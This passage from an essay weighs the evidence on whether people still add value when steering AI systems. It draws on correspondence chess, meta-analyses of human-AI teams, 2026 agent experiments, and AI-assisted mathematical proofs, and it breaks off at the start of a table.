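By the 32nd final (2020 to 2022), such chances had almost gone. Edwards won the title with two wins, one of them because of a clerical error, whereas Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. In his game against Sergey Osipov, Edwards followed a four-step plan to lure one of Black's pawns down the board. By his count, it took him 37 moves to get the pawn to take one of the steps he needed. He believed he could force the next step, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The rules let a player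 claim a draw after 50 such moves, so he tried something else and drew.

Later results were even closer. Three players had already shared the 31st title, and ten shared first place in the 33rd final, which ended in 2025. Removing opening knowledge did not reliably separate the players either. Chess960 shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces, so opening books are of little use, but eight players shared the ICCF's 2022–23 Chess960 World Cup and two shared the next one.

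### What the draws hide

The draws in correspondence chess are consistent with people now adding nothing, but the results would look much the same if people still added a little.

A chess game can only be won, lost or drawn, and most players believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. When both sides rarely make a losing mistake, the better player has few chances to win. Suppose an engine alone makes a losing mistake in 2% of its games, and a centaur with the same engine makes one in 1%. The person has halved the number of losing mistakes, but if the two play each other, the centaur wins only 2% of the games, loses 1% and draws 97%.

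In a 16-game match, the most likely outcome is 16 draws. Over 1,200 games, the centaur would win about 24 and lose about 12, a difference only twice what luck typically produces. No correspondence final is nearly long enough to reveal a benefit of this size.

The finals also lack a control group. Every entrant is officially a person with whatever engines she chooses, and we can't tell from the results who studied each position for days and who copied the first recommendation. The 33rd final had ten joint champions. If several of them only copied, that would be strong evidence that study no longer helps, but if they were all hard-working analysts, the tie would show only that they were equally good.

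Draws became common in human-machine chess before people stopped contributing to the results. In Krakowski and colleagues' data, 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games were drawn. The share of draws rose from 54% in the second freestyle final to 75% in the third, after the organisers gave teams more time. Nickel suspected that the extra time had improved the play and that teams were also taking fewer risks. A rise in draws can therefore mean that people are contributing more, or that there is less left for them to contribute.

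Most problems people might take to an oracle have more room for improvement than a chess game. One proof can be more general than another, and one drug can be more effective. Halving the error rate in a 50-step proof could decide whether the proof succeeds, even if halving it in correspondence chess doesn't change the tournament standings.

### What people contributed

The players' own accounts identify three contributions fairly clearly.

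People could help by choosing between engines. In 2005 the leading programs had different weaknesses, and a person who knew them could judge which program to trust in a given position. The two Czech winners of the fourth event said knowing the engines' strengths and weaknesses had helped them more than special preparation, which they had skipped. In the fifth final, Dagh Nielsen used only Rybka but ran two copies, one to search deeply for the best move and one to compare several alternatives. He thought knowing when one engine was wrong could be worth more than having a second opinion.

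This advantage shrank as the engines' recognisable weaknesses disappeared. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) argues that choosing between engines has become useful again because modern programs work on quite different principles, but that a program now makes the choice. The post describes a system that combined up to ten AI players with different strategies, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero. The system played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles designed to defeat computers. When one approach failed, it switched to another, much as Cramton and Stephen had done by hand.

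People also chose and prepared the openings. Nickel considered this more important than hardware, and it let a player steer the game toward positions that the opponent's engine misjudged. But a new opening move stays secret only until someone plays it. In the fifth freestyle final, one team tried to copy a quick win from the previous round and met an improvement that its opponent had already prepared. Edwards lists tools that have since made this knowledge widely available, including a record of the moves that users play online and a database with a computer evaluation of every opening move. Preparation still matters, but a person with a good database no longer has to devise it.

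The remaining contribution, planning beyond the engine's horizon, is the closest to steering an oracle. An engine searches a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates who is better. If the decisive event lies one move further on, it may not affect the estimate. Mission Control lost this way to the centaur Flyingfatman in the first round of the sixth final. White's attack worked only because of a queen sacrifice six moves later, which Mission Control did not find in time. Flyingfatman's operator found the attack by briefly stepping forward along a line and consulting the engine again. Mission Control's search reached the sacrifice two or three moves later, and it resigned.

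That session was a short series of questions to the engine. If an engine can look 20 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), and a person plays out the next six and asks again, together they have looked 26 half-moves ahead along that line. The person only has to guess which line deserves a closer look, and can do that without seeing as far ahead as the engine. These guesses lost their value as engines searched further and judged quiet positions better. Edwards dates the sharpest change to the arrival of engines that use neural networks to evaluate positions. He thought the main remaining hope for people was slow manoeuvring in fixed structures, as in his game against Osipov, and even that was not enough to win.

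### An oracle that does not search

In human-machine chess teams, known as centaurs, the engine did nearly all of the searching, with or without a human partner. It tried moves, examined the replies and backed up from failures before the person saw anything. The person could supply a better starting point or overrule the result. With a pure oracle, the person has to do the searching. The decline of centaurs may therefore be better evidence about present reasoning models, which search within each answer, than about an oracle that gives only a quick judgement.

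Chess now has something like that oracle. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind, 2024) presents a neural network that evaluates a position without working through the moves that might follow. Suppose a person has three minutes to choose a move using such a network. She sets up a position, reads the network's estimate, and decides which position to try next. If each check takes 10 seconds, she gets through 18 positions.

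A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so even examining every reply to every move would mean checking about 900 positions, which would take two and a half hours. Suppose instead that the network always picks three moves worth considering. Looking one half-move ahead then means checking 3 positions, the second half-move adds 9 more, and the third adds 27. The table shows how far different searchers would get in three minutes. The speeds are round numbers for illustration.

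| Searcher | Positions in three minutes | Complete half-moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Person, one position every 10 seconds | 18 | 2 |
| Program using the same network, 1,000 a second | 180,000 | 10 |
| Conventional engine, 1 million a second | 180 million | 16 |

The conventional engine examines ten million times as many positions as the person but looks only eight times as far ahead, because each further half-move triples the work. Good judgement about a few moves can therefore make up for a large disadvantage in speed. For the same reason, extra time extends the person's search only slowly. She would need three hours to look six half-moves ahead, and about 31 eight-hour days to match the program's ten.

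She could look further by being more selective. If she followed only the most plausible move each time, her 18 checks would take her 18 half-moves along a single line, further than the engine's complete search. But if she had a 5% chance of missing the right move at each step, the line would be sound only about 40% of the time. A good player might do better by spending most of her checks on the moves that worry her. Practical engines can be selective too, and search promising lines further than others.

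In this version of chess, the person adds something because the network evaluates only the current position, but a very simple program can add much more. Every question to the network has the same form ("how good is this position?"), every answer is a number, and the rules specify exactly which positions can come next. The program therefore only has to try moves and compare numbers, and it needs no understanding of chess beyond what the network already has.

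Research questions are usually harder to search than chess positions. Nobody can list every possible next step in a proof or an experiment the way a program can list the 30 or so legal moves in a chess position, and an oracle's estimate of how promising a step is may be unreliable. Chess engines also improved through enormous numbers of games with clear results, whereas a research programme may take years to succeed or fail. Human judgement about what to try next could therefore stay useful for longer than it did in chess, unless models learn that too.

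The speed gap in the table also depends on how quickly the oracle answers, and it would almost vanish if each answer took 45 minutes.

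## Experiments comparing people with AI to AI alone

Experiments can directly test what a person adds to an AI, which chess tournaments could not isolate. Researchers give the same task to one group of people without AI and to another with an AI's help, and sometimes also to the AI alone.

An experiment can show that a person improves on an AI's results only if it also tests the AI alone. Researchers call it augmentation when a team does better than the person alone, and synergy when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A pupil who copies an AI's answers but introduces a few mistakes gets a better mark than she would have got by herself and a worse one than the AI, so she shows augmentation without synergy. Augmentation is evidence that the AI helps the person, but the case for steering needs evidence that the person adds something to what the AI can do alone.

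### The average result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code, so the paper expresses differences in score in a common unit, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a slight correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

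Teams of a person and an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score 6.4 points more than the person alone and 2.3 points less than whichever of the two was better.

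The second figure slightly understates how well steering works. Steering should be compared with AI alone, but the figure compares each team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In some experiments that was the person, so a team could beat the AI comfortably and still count as a failure. The better of the two is also chosen from the experiment's own results, so lucky scores make the standard slightly too high. Neither problem matters much on tasks where the AI is clearly stronger.

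*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer analysis that covers generative AI, such as chatbots and coding assistants. AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers, and the system adds new studies as they appear. By October 2026 it had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

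Only 171 of the comparisons, less than 9%, could contribute to that last figure, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The figure looks worse than the earlier 0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is weak evidence that adding people to AI does more harm than it used to. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage.

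### Who would have done better alone

The averages in the 2024 analysis combine two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI with each working alone, the team outperformed both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by a g of 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. In one task, people identified birds in photographs, and in another, they tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last two columns are estimates that assume the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and that the team is right when both are right and wrong when both are wrong.

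| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Team | How often the team sided with the right one | How often the AI was the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 86% | 39% |
| Hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 60% | 69% |

Under these assumptions, either the person or the AI, but not both, was right about 36% of the birds and 48% of the reviews. The person could change the result only in these cases, by choosing whom to believe. With the birds she chose correctly 86% of the time, while always believing the AI would have been correct 39% of the time. With the reviews she made the result worse, because she chose correctly 60% of the time and always believing the AI would have been correct 69% of the time.

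So steering helps when the person is better than the model at the particular choice she is making, not just good at it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also tend to know when to trust the AI, which would explain why the teams did well on birds and badly on reviews.

### Deciding, creating and learning

The type of task mattered too. Teams did 0.27 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when choosing from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when creating something, such as a text or an image. There were only 34 comparisons for creative tasks, so the true effect for them could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

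One possible reason is that creative work is easier to divide. A person can decide what a picture should show and leave the AI to fill in the details, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. *AutoAnalysis* also found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of the work. That result is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, it is mildly encouraging for steering, which also divides the work.

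The participants may also have had too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that gave this feedback. With it, human–AI teams outperformed the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.12. Without it, they did worse by 0.17, although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

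Explanations made a larger difference. When the AI explained its answers, the estimate was 0.30 in the team's favour if participants also learned the right answers (from only 24 comparisons) and 0.31 against the team if they got no feedback (from 148). A plausible reason is that an explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right, and people need feedback to learn when to doubt it.

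Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, since none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. In the three experiments with case-by-case data, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to learn from. That would reduce the losses, but someone who always followed the AI would only match its performance, so people who want to outperform it also have to learn when it is wrong.

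Most of these experiments test steering only indirectly. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after input from an AI. The cases were usually unrelated, with one piece of advice for each. A person steering an oracle, however, has to choose questions that build on one another. The averages are therefore better evidence of how well people judge answers than of how well they choose questions.

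### Fifteen rounds of drawing an animal

Several experiments from 2026 had many steps. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh et al., 2026) studied "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI writes it. The task was to copy a picture of an animal in SVG, a language that describes drawings as code. Each chain had 15 rounds. In a typical round, a selector kept the better of the latest drawing and the previous one, and then an instructor wrote what to change. GPT-5 always wrote the code.

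People did the selecting and instructing in the human-led chains, and GPT-5 did both in the AI-led chains. Other people then rated how closely each drawing resembled the original. The two groups started about level, but the human-led drawings improved over the rounds while the AI-led ones got worse. By the last round, the human-led drawings were about one point ahead on the raters' scale, a very large difference compared with the spread of the scores.

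Hu and colleagues also split the two roles between people and GPT-5. These are the average ratings over the last three rounds.

| Instructor | Selector | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| Person | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 | Person | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |

The difference between the top two rows could easily be chance, so people could leave the selecting to GPT-5 without loss. Their advantage came mainly from the instructions they wrote, which averaged 18 words and mostly said what to change. GPT-5's instructions averaged 755 words and described the animal in great detail. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words did not help, which suggests that its instructions mentioned the wrong things.

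Other chains assigned each role at random to a person or GPT-5 in a fixed proportion. With people in 75% of the rounds, the rating was 2.23, so giving GPT-5 a quarter of the rounds lost almost half of the human advantage. With people in 25% of the rounds, the rating was 1.85, not clearly better than with no people. This suggests that a scaffold that passes only one round in 20 to a person may gain little from it, unless it picks the right round.

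Both groups had the same number of rounds and the same model writing the code, but Hu and colleagues did not equalise time or cost. The groups also saw the current drawing in different forms in the main comparison, GPT-5 as code and people as a picture. When GPT-5 saw only the picture, the human lead shrank to 0.59 and the AI-led drawings stayed at about the same level instead of getting worse. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from the form in which GPT-5 received the drawing. The human lead was also smaller, at 0.45, when Claude Opus 4.5 did the selecting and instructing.

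The human instructors had no private information about the picture, but they had an advantage because human raters judged the likenesses, and the instructors presumably saw the drawings much as the raters did. When GPT-5 rated the same drawings, it gave the human-led and AI-led ones almost equal scores overall. People should have a similar advantage whenever the aim is to please other people, as in design or writing, but not in a mathematical proof, where the standard of success doesn't depend on human taste.

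### Plans for long programming tasks

Passing a set of tests is a less personal standard. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LongCLI-Bench*, collected 20 programming tasks that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. They compared two agents, Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, under five arrangements:

- a single attempt with no help;
- self-correction, in which the agent tried up to three times and saw the test results of its previous attempt;
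- a plan, which a person supplied at the start and which contained no detailed code;
- interactive guidance, in which the agent could ask a person for help up to three times and received explanations and next steps, but no code;
- a plan together with interactive guidance.

The table shows the percentage of tasks passed and the average running time.

| Arrangement | Codex passed | Codex time | Claude Code passed | Claude Code time |
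|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 15.0% | 8.8 min | 16.7% | 17.6 min |
| Self-correction | 40.0% | 26.7 min | 55.0% | 43.8 min |
| Plan | 41.7% | 10.7 min | 58.3% | 15.4 min |
| Interactive guidance | 45.0% | 25.9 min | 58.3% | 39.6 min |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 min | 61.7% | 35.4 min |

The plan raised Codex's pass rate from 15% with a single attempt to 41.7%, and Claude Code's from 16.7% to 58.3%. But an agent with only one attempt does little searching, so self-correction is a fairer comparison. Human help beat self-correction by only 2 to 10 percentage points. One task is worth 5 points, so the difference in quality is small and may be due to chance.

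The saving in time is more convincing. Agents given a human-written plan did about as well as agents using self-correction, in 35% to 40% of the running time. Many unaided attempts failed near the start, which a plan may prevent. With Claude Code, interactive guidance took more than twice as long as the plan and passed no more tasks, so a person's time may have been best spent on the early decisions. However, the running times exclude the time spent writing the plan, and Feng and colleagues do not estimate the cost of the human work.

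The two sides also had different information. The researchers had written a working solution for every task before testing the agents, so whoever supplied the plans may have known a route that worked. A person guiding an AI on an open problem has no known solution to draw on. The self-correcting agent had an advantage too, because it saw test results, and many open problems have no tests. The experiment shows that a good plan is valuable, but not how often a person without the solution would come up with one.

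### Taking over the mouse

*ProSoftArena* (2026) is a collection of 436 tasks in professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop. For the human-AI experiments, the researchers used only the code editor VSCode and two models, GPT-5 and the open model Qwen2.5-VL. In the takeover arrangement, an expert watched the agent and could take control at any moment, fix a mistake and hand the task back.

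On the harder tasks, letting the expert take over raised GPT-5's success rate from 26.7% to 73.3% and Qwen's from 6.7% to 66.7%. The expert stepped in about three times per task with GPT-5 and four times with Qwen. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so there were probably only about 15 harder tasks.

The gains look less impressive when the expert's time is counted. The expert spent 47.5 seconds per harder task operating the computer for GPT-5 and 62.4 seconds for Qwen. Across all the software in *ProSoftArena*, people needed an average of 83.1 seconds to do a task of this level by themselves. On the simpler tasks, correcting GPT-5 took 16 seconds, slightly more than the 14.8 seconds people needed for the whole task. VSCode tasks may be longer or shorter than average, and the expert's times don't include time spent watching.

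The expert carried out the missing steps herself instead of asking the model to do them, so the team had extra labour as well as extra judgement. She also knew how to use the program, whereas the agents often failed because they could not find a feature or clicked in the wrong place. The comparison is therefore good evidence that experts can rescue weak agents, but poor evidence for steering.

### Choosing what a model learns from

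A person's contribution was easier to isolate in *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents tried to improve small language models in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming. In each of five rounds, the agent searched a public library for training data, chose which examples to use and saw the effect on one set of tests. The final scores came from other tests, which the agent never saw.

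In the human version, the agent still searched for and downloaded the data, but a person chose the training examples. The data limit, training procedure and tests were the same. The table gives the average score over the five subjects, using the strongest agent for each model.

| Model | Before training | Strongest agent | Person choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.2 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
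| Ministral-3-3B | 26.9 | 32.2 | 39.1 |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 38.5 | 38.7 | 39.7 |

Averaged over the three models, the person scored 41.8 and the strongest agents 39.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that the person matched or beat the strongest agent on every model, which is fair if the small deficit on Qwen counts as a tie. But more than four-fifths of the person's advantage comes from one result, mathematics on Ministral, where the person scored 65.7 and the agent 34.6. In science, the person scored lower than the agent on all three models, and on two of them the score was lower than before any training.

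The agents had trouble with mathematics because they tended to choose short worked solutions. The total amount of text was limited, so short examples let them include more. Models trained on these gave shorter answers and got more of them wrong. In one run, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 lost 20 points in mathematics this way in the first round, then recovered in the second by switching to long solutions.

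Someone who reads a few examples might well notice the problem before training. The agents had access to the same examples, but they opened no full entries in 49 of the 50 rounds that Wang and colleagues logged. The person may only have looked at material that the agents ignored, and a better scaffold could require the agents to read it.

However, she can't have read all of the training data, because a round could contain up to 15 million tokens, which would take an average reader almost 800 hours. She must have sampled the examples or judged them by their source. Her time is missing from the results, while each agent had about 30 minutes and $3 of computing per round to make its decisions. The comparison therefore held the training budget equal, but not the time and computing spent choosing the data.

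### Knowing when to involve the person

The results for mathematics and science show why an overall ranking of person and model is too crude. Suppose a model picks a good next step 80% of the time and a person only 70%. If she makes every choice, she lowers the success rate by 10 points. But suppose that on one choice in ten she succeeds 90% of the time and the model only 30%. If she makes only those choices, the success rate rises to 86%. In general, it changes by

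(share of choices she takes over) × (her success rate on them − the model's success rate on them).

A person who is worse than the model overall can therefore still improve the search if someone recognises the choices on which she is better. She could watch every step and identify those choices herself, as the expert in *ProSoftArena* did, but this would take much more of her attention than having the model flag them for her.

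*ProSoftArena* also tested this by letting the agents ask the expert to perform an action, but they rarely did. GPT-5 asked an average of 0.3 times per task on the harder tasks and succeeded on 33.3% of them, compared with 26.7% without the option to ask. It never asked on the simpler tasks, although it failed almost half of them.

Newer models did much better in a simpler setting. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a model and a person in the same small maze, each controlling one figure. The team won as soon as either figure reached the target. On each turn the model either moved its own figure or gave the turn to the person, with or without a suggested direction. Sometimes the person started two steps closer to the target, sometimes the model did, and sometimes they started equally far away.

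GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 27B and Command A+ could each solve nearly every maze alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B gave the person the first turn 82.5% of the time when she was closer to the goal than they were, and never otherwise. Command A+ was almost as selective. The older Command R, which solved only 22% of the mazes alone, gave the person the first turn more often when the two were equally close than when she was closer. A strong model that rarely involves people may therefore be dividing the work sensibly, while a weak one may involve them often for no good reason.

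Four of the researchers played the human part. The experiment used only four models, too few to establish a trend. Li and colleagues counted turns, not seconds, so a slow human move counted the same as a fast one. The model had the whole map, while the person saw only her surroundings. Every model always suggested a direction on the first turn. The person contributed her position in the maze, and the models mostly directed her movement.

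The maze also made her advantage unusually easy to recognise, because the model could count the steps from each figure to the target. A model deciding when to ask a mathematician about a proof would have to estimate how likely the mathematician is to notice something it missed.

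## Guided and unguided AI in research

Unlike a model in a maze, a mathematician working on an open problem can't count the steps to her goal. Nobody knows in advance which decisions will matter, or whether she or an AI model would make them better. Even so, AI systems solved, or helped to solve, many open problems in 2025 and 2026. In some cases a person guided the model for days, and in others nobody intervened during the search. Hardly any of these problems were attempted both with and without guidance, so most comparisons involve different problems and models.

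### Three evenings on Nesterov's method

Gradient descent is a way to find the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a faster version that adds a kind of momentum. After k steps, the remaining height above the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/k² instead of 1/k. Some functions have many equally low points, and for four decades nobody knew whether Nesterov's method always settles at one of them or can drift among them forever. Jang and Ryu (2025) proved in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that it always settles at one of them.

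OpenAI's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026) describes how Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked with ChatGPT from 8 p.m. to midnight on three consecutive evenings. He corrected its mistakes, added valid steps to a growing prompt, and abandoned dead ends. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) reports that the work took about twelve hours and nearly a dozen approaches. To have the model check an argument, Ryu started a new conversation, which worked better than asking in the one that had produced it.

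About 80% of the model's arguments were wrong, so a chain of unfiltered arguments would probably have failed. Jang and Ryu describe their role as filtering. They discarded wrong arguments, collected the facts that remained, chose promising lines of argument and judged when an approach was exhausted.

The idea that worked is short. Replace the separate steps with a smooth path, like that of a rolling ball, and suppose the path keeps returning close to two different lowest points, a and b. For each of the two there is a quantity, similar to energy, that never increases and so approaches a fixed value. Subtracting one quantity from the other cancels most of the terms, and what is left forces

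|X − a|² − |X − b|²

to approach a fixed value too, where X is the position on the path. Near a, this difference is close to −|a − b|². Near b, it is close to +|a − b|². It can settle only if the two values are equal, so a and b must be the same point.

Ryu and several other researchers had missed this in earlier attempts. It isn't entirely clear who found it this time. According to OpenAI, the model's suggestion for restructuring the equations was wrong as written, but Ryu saw something useful in it, developed it and wrote out the proof. The paper, however, credits ChatGPT with producing the final argument.

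A later result makes it harder to judge the value of the twelve hours. After the announcement, James R. Lee sent Jang and Ryu a single prompt from which the same model, GPT-5 Pro, had produced a complete proof. Jang and Ryu tried it and got a correct proof on the third attempt. The prompt's last sentence suggested considering pairs of possible end points, which they call a mild hint. It seems a fairly strong one, since the whole argument depends on comparing two such points. The prompt also asked for a proof that the path settles, which revealed the answer to a question that had been open. Still, a program that tried a hundred one-sentence hints and checked the results might well have found this one.

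A program might not have started from the smooth path, though. GPT-5 and later models failed when Jang and Ryu asked them to prove the result directly for Nesterov's separate steps. Given the smooth proof as a guide, a model adapted it after one prompt. The most valuable human decision may therefore have been to solve an easier problem first, as researchers in this field had been doing since 2014.

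Ryu estimates that the model let him explore ideas 3 to 10 times as fast. He says he might have needed weeks alone, and in practice would have given up after three days. These estimates do not measure how much he helped the model.

His filter also failed once. An early version of the paper included partial results for a related problem with weaker friction. The model's argument looked like a natural extension of the main proof, and Jang and Ryu checked it less carefully because it was a side result. They missed an error that invalidated the whole argument.

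### Thirty-one explorations in an hour

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, spent several weeks on a puzzle about a cube of points with m points along each edge. Three arrows start at each point, one along each axis, and an arrow that leaves the cube on one side re-enters on the opposite side. The task is to colour the arrows with three colours so that each colour forms a single loop through all m³ points. Knuth had a solution for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but they wanted one rule for all sizes.

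*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem after Stappers gave it the problem in Knuth's exact words. The model ran 31 explorations in about an hour. It tried simple formulas, then a brute-force search, which was too slow because even the smallest cube has about 10²¹ possible colourings. In exploration 15 it divided the cube into layers that the arrows cross in order. By exploration 25 it had concluded that random search could find individual solutions but no general rule. A near miss in exploration 27 led to a proof in exploration 29 that this approach was impossible. In exploration 30 the model went back to a solution from exploration 20 and found that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. In exploration 31 it turned this into a rule that worked for 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

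This was a search with backtracking, and the model chose the steps. Stappers told it to write up each exploration before starting another, and had to repeat the instruction after every two or three test programs, which suggests 10 to 15 reminders. He also restarted it when it stopped on random errors, and some earlier results were lost each time. Knuth doesn't mention Stappers giving it any mathematical hints. A scaffold could do most of what Stappers did, since saving notes and restarting a crashed program need no judgement.

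Each round took about two minutes. If a person had spent a minute choosing every next step, the rounds would have taken an hour and a half instead of an hour, a small delay for a problem that had already taken weeks. It is unclear whether a person would have chosen better steps.

People did the rest of the work on odd sizes. Stappers tested the rule for all odd m up to 101, and Knuth proved that it always works. Knuth also showed that it is one of exactly 760 solutions of the same kind. Stappers asked the model to continue with even sizes, but it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own test programs, so he stopped.

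Other models finished the even case. According to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex generated a complicated rule for even sizes, and GPT-5.4 Pro helped produce a complete proof of it. A later search by several agents found a much simpler rule and checked it for sizes up to 2,000, and an AI workflow then drafted a 46-page proof. So Stappers's failed hour was due more to the model he was using than to the problem.

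### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the important zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026.

In a note quoted at length in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), Alpöge writes that since his student days he had tried to learn every tool the problem might need, expecting to attack it decades later. He thought of combining two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

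Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* gives more detail about what Alpöge and Claude each contributed. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge substituted a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested a length equal to the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

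The intensive work took about six weeks, according to Ekonomist's *Matematik dünyası bu iddiayı konuşuyor*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Mint's *Who is Levent Alpöge?* dates the discovery to 15 November. Reports do not give the number of prompts, so it is impossible to tell how many important decisions Alpöge made. They do show that his and the model's roles changed. He chose the direction early on, while he still understood the problem better than the model did. By the end he was no longer an expert in the mathematics Claude was using, and he warned that his own summary of it, which drew on a machine-written one, "might make zero sense".

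Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover things that neither could alone. Judging whether the machine could have succeeded alone requires an attempt without human help, and there had been one three months earlier.

In August 2026 an Anthropic employee, Jarred Sumner, set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів*, citing TechCrunch, says that he had no specialist training in mathematics and that the model then ran the project itself for a day and a half. It tried 650 ideas, used 60 subagents and wrote 31 million tokens. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's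 mathematicians validated the proof of this result.

Nobody could have steered that run closely, because spending a minute on each of the 650 ideas would have taken almost 11 hours, and reading all the text would have taken about 1,600 hours. But Anthropic's model reached the full theorem when an expert chose the direction. Without an expert, it reached a partial result, using techniques that the company did not expect to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

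This is about the closest recorded comparison in mathematics between guided and unguided attempts at the same problem. It favours guidance, but the evidence is weak. Alpöge's project lasted about 28 times as long and came later, in a year when models improved quickly. Sumner's run may also have been partly guided, since the resulting paper, which lists Claude as its author, says he "posed the problem and guided the investigation". A fair test would give the August model six weeks alone, or the November model a day and a half.

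### Results with little human direction

AI has resolved other problems with less human help, or at least with less that anyone has described. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* counts the result among a series of AI successes that year. The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Because it concerns how that number grows as points are added, the model had to find a construction that works for larger and larger sets, rather than a single arrangement. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month.

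OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT in October 2026, and Anthropic published a rival one the same year. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of the choices. Computer scientists had widely believed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of choices, but both algorithms disprove this. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic dates the core of its method to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, and says that an internal Claude model found it with no human input.

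In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage a quantum computer can gain when it reads unstructured data. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system, running an Anthropic model that is not public, found the proof on the third day of a run. Later that month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points of a network, in time proportional to the size of the network and without using random numbers. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in a passage that Scott Aaronson quoted on his blog. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result. This work was valuable, but it did not steer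 the search, because it began after the search had ended.

Sometimes the human contribution during a search is only encouragement. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. According to the article, the model only had to be told not to give up. Such an instruction can matter a great deal, but it doesn't depend on the model's last answer, so a person can write it once and let a scaffold send it.

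The table orders these cases roughly by how much people directed the search.

| Result | Main human contribution | Time, where known |
|---|---|---|
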